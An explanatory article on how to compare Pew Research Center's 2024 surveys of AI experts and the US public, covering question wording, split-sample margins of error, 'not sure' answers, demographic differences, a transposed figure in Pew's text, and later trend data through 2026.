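Differences in the questions, as well as differences in opinion, can produce a gap between the experts' answers and the public's. Before relying on a gap, a reader should check that both groups answered the same question at about the same time and that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The best place to start is the topline, the published table that lists the exact wording of each question and the percentage of respondents who gave each answer.

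### The same questions, with one exception

In Pew Research Center's topline, nearly all the questions for experts match those for adults word for word and come in the same order. Pew also rotated many of the answer options in both surveys. For example, some respondents saw "more excited than concerned" first and others saw "more concerned than excited" first, so any tendency to pick the first option should roughly cancel out.

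Using the same answer options is as important as using the same question wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of Americans and found that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, so fewer report a positive view. In Pew's surveys, 38% of experts and 38% of adults said they were equally concerned and excited. Comparing Pew's experts with the public in another pollster's survey that lacked this middle option would distort the gap between them.

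Pew asked the two groups different questions in one case. It asked adults how often they interact with AI, and 27% answered several times a day or more. It asked experts how often "people in the U.S." do, and 79% gave that answer. The 52-point gap does not show that experts interact with AI more often than the public, because Pew never asked experts how often they interact with it themselves.

The gap between the two sets of answers also doesn't measure how far the public underestimates its contact with AI. Suppose 60% of adults interact with AI several times a day, and everyone knows it. Then 60% of adults would give that answer about themselves, but nearly every expert could give it about people in general. The gap would be about 40 points even though both groups answered correctly.

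### What each group had in mind

Pew Research Center began its first AI question for adults by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The expert half of the questionnaire contains no definition. Right after the screening questions, Pew asked experts whether they felt excited or concerned.

Most experts hardly needed a definition of AI, while only 40% of adults had heard or read a lot about it, and the two groups may have pictured different things. The examples in Pew's definition, speech and picture recognition, are fairly mild, so the definition might have made adults a little less worried. Pew did not test this by giving the definition to only some respondents, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

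All the experts answered online in English, while 4% of the adults answered by phone and some answered in Spanish. The phone interviews can't have mattered much. Even if speaking to an interviewer shifted those answers by 10 points, the overall result would move by about 0.4 points, or somewhat more if the phone respondents had larger weights than average.

### Questions that only half the respondents saw

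Pew split some of its questions between two versions of the survey, called forms, and assigned each respondent to one at random. This let it cover 20 sectors and occupations while asking each person about only ten.

| | Form 1 | Form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on | Medical care, K-12 education, elections, the economy, criminal justice | Arts and entertainment, personal relationships, how people do their jobs, the environment, news |
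| Jobs for | Lawyers, software engineers, cashiers, factory workers, doctors | Teachers, journalists, truck drivers, musicians, mental health therapists |
| Adults | 2,701 | 2,709 |
| Experts | 529 | 484 |

The smaller groups make these results less precise. By the textbook formula, the experts' margin of error rises from 3.1 points to about 4.3 on Form 1 and 4.5 on Form 2. For adults, it rises from 1.6 to about 2.3, assuming that weighting reduces precision as much in each half as in the whole sample.

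The split also limits comparisons between topics. For instance, 84% of experts expected AI to improve medical care and 73% expected it to improve how people do their jobs, but different experts answered the two questions, so readers can't work out how many were optimistic about both.

### Is the gap bigger than chance?

Pew did not select its experts at random, so the margins of error for their answers are only a rough guide to how large a gap might arise by chance.

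When two groups are surveyed separately, the margin of error for the difference between their results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. This is smaller than the two margins added together, because both results are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

Take the finding that 57% of experts and 55% of adults want more control over how AI is used in their lives:

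√(3.1² + 1.6²) = 3.5

The two-point gap is within the 3.5-point margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the two groups differ. They may still differ, since the experts' true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 points below the public's to 5.5 points above it.

The difference between male and female experts is much clearer. Among the men, 63% said AI will have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Women were 21% of the 1,013 experts, or about 213 people, so the margin of error for a result near 50% among them is about 6.7 points. The gap between men and women is 27 points, with a nominal margin of about 7.

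The same method gives these results for other comparisons. The calculations are not Pew's, and they allow for the adults' weights.

| Answer | Groups compared | Gap (points) | Nominal margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government will go too far in regulating AI | Experts 28%, adults 21% | 7 | 3.1 |
| AI will be good for elections | Experts 11%, adults 9% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Fewer jobs for factory workers | Experts 60%, adults 67% | 7 | 4.7 |
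| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | Experts 62%, adults 33% | 29 | 4.8 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | Business experts 63%, university experts 55% | 8 | 7.5 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Business experts 48%, university experts 56% | 8 | 7.7 |

Neither gap in the last two rows is strong evidence of a difference. Pew rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so a gap of 8 points could be anything from 7 to 9. McClain and colleagues describe the two groups of experts as holding similar views of the government, but they don't describe the groups' optimism that way, though the gap is equally large.

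Small gaps also need caution because the two surveys share almost 60 items. If experts and adults really agreed on every one, chance alone would push about three gaps past their 95% margins, but it would not produce a gap of 27 or 29 points.

### What "not sure" can hide

On every question that offered "not sure" as an answer, a larger share of adults than of experts chose it. This can make the groups look more alike than they are.

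Nearly equal shares of adults (55%) and experts (57%) wanted more control. But 26% of adults were not sure, compared with 4% of experts, and only 19% of adults were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 38% of experts. Among those who were sure, 74% of adults (55 ÷ 74) and 60% of experts (57 ÷ 95) wanted more control, a gap of 14 points.

The first calculation describes everyone who answered and the second describes people with a definite opinion, so neither is the single correct one. But a claim that experts and the public agree is more convincing if it holds under both calculations, and this one doesn't. The headline result does. Excluding people who were unsure, about 60% of experts and 20% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 40 points instead of 39.

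### Comparing men with men and the young with the young

The experts were mostly men and much younger than the public, so part of the headline gap could reflect gender or age rather than expertise. Pew's published tables allow a partial check:

| Expect a positive effect on the US | Experts | Adults | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Men | 63% | 22% | 41 |
| Women | 36% | 12% | 24 |
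| Under 30 | 57% | 21% | 36 |

Age explains very little of the gap between experts and the public. Gender explains more, but female experts were still three times as likely as other women to be positive about AI.

Race and education are harder to check. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public sample were positive, nearly twice the overall figure, though the sample of Asian adults mainly covers English speakers. Pew published no expert results by race and no public results for adults with postgraduate degrees, which 86% of the experts had. A researcher could calculate the postgraduate results from the public survey's raw data, and comparing the experts with that group would be fairer than comparing them with all adults.

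### Checking the text against the topline

McClain and colleagues write that 21% of experts and 16% of adults were unsure whether the government would regulate AI too much or too little. In the topline, these figures are reversed, with 21% of adults and 16% of experts unsure.

The topline's figures are correct, since each group's answers add up to 100%. The figures in the text add up to 95% for adults and 105% for experts. The error in the text would also make regulation the only subject on which experts were less sure than the public.

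The web version of the chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), has the same mistake. It was still there in a copy saved on 25 May 2026, more than a year after publication. The mistake affects one sentence and none of the main findings, but anyone who quotes that sentence will get the comparison backwards.

Other mismatches are harmless. The topline shows 4% of adults expecting a very positive effect and 12% a somewhat positive one, but the text gives the total as 17% rather than 16%. Pew evidently added the exact figures before rounding. The topline also shows that 47% had used a chatbot, compared with 33% in the text. The 47% covers only the 72% of adults who had heard of chatbots, and 47% of 72% is about a third.

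### The age of the answers

The adults answered during one week in August 2024, while Pew invited most of the experts in October. The delay of about two months probably made little difference for general attitudes. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 52% in summer 2023 to 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

The delay may matter more for questions tied to the news, such as how AI will affect elections. Most experts answered in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and 61% expected a negative effect, compared with 50% of adults surveyed in August. Some of that gap could be due to the timing.

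Both surveys ended before the November 2024 election and the change of administration that followed. Answers about whether "the U.S. government" can regulate AI are especially likely to be out of date. In August 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that it could. People often trust the federal government more when their own party runs it, so those figures may be quite different now.

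Pew has continued to ask the public whether it is more excited or more concerned. The newest figures come from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, in a topline from Pew Research Center (2026):

| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Adults, December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| Adults, July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
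| Adults, August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| Adults, June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| Adults, June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| Experts, August–October 2024 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The 2021 question included the definition of AI and referred to "computer programs", so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. The overall figures have barely changed since 2024.

Those totals were steady, but views within some age groups changed substantially. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47%. The comparison of young experts with young adults is therefore more out of date than the comparison of experts with the whole public.

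Views on jobs have changed too. In 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 71% did, a rise of 7 points with a margin of error of about 2. Among experts, 39% expected this in 2024, but subtracting that from the public's 71% would mix the difference between the groups with the change over time.

Updating the comparison would require a new survey of AI experts, and Pew does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Its recent AI research has covered only the public. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) uses a February survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), published in October, uses a June survey of 3,488 adults.
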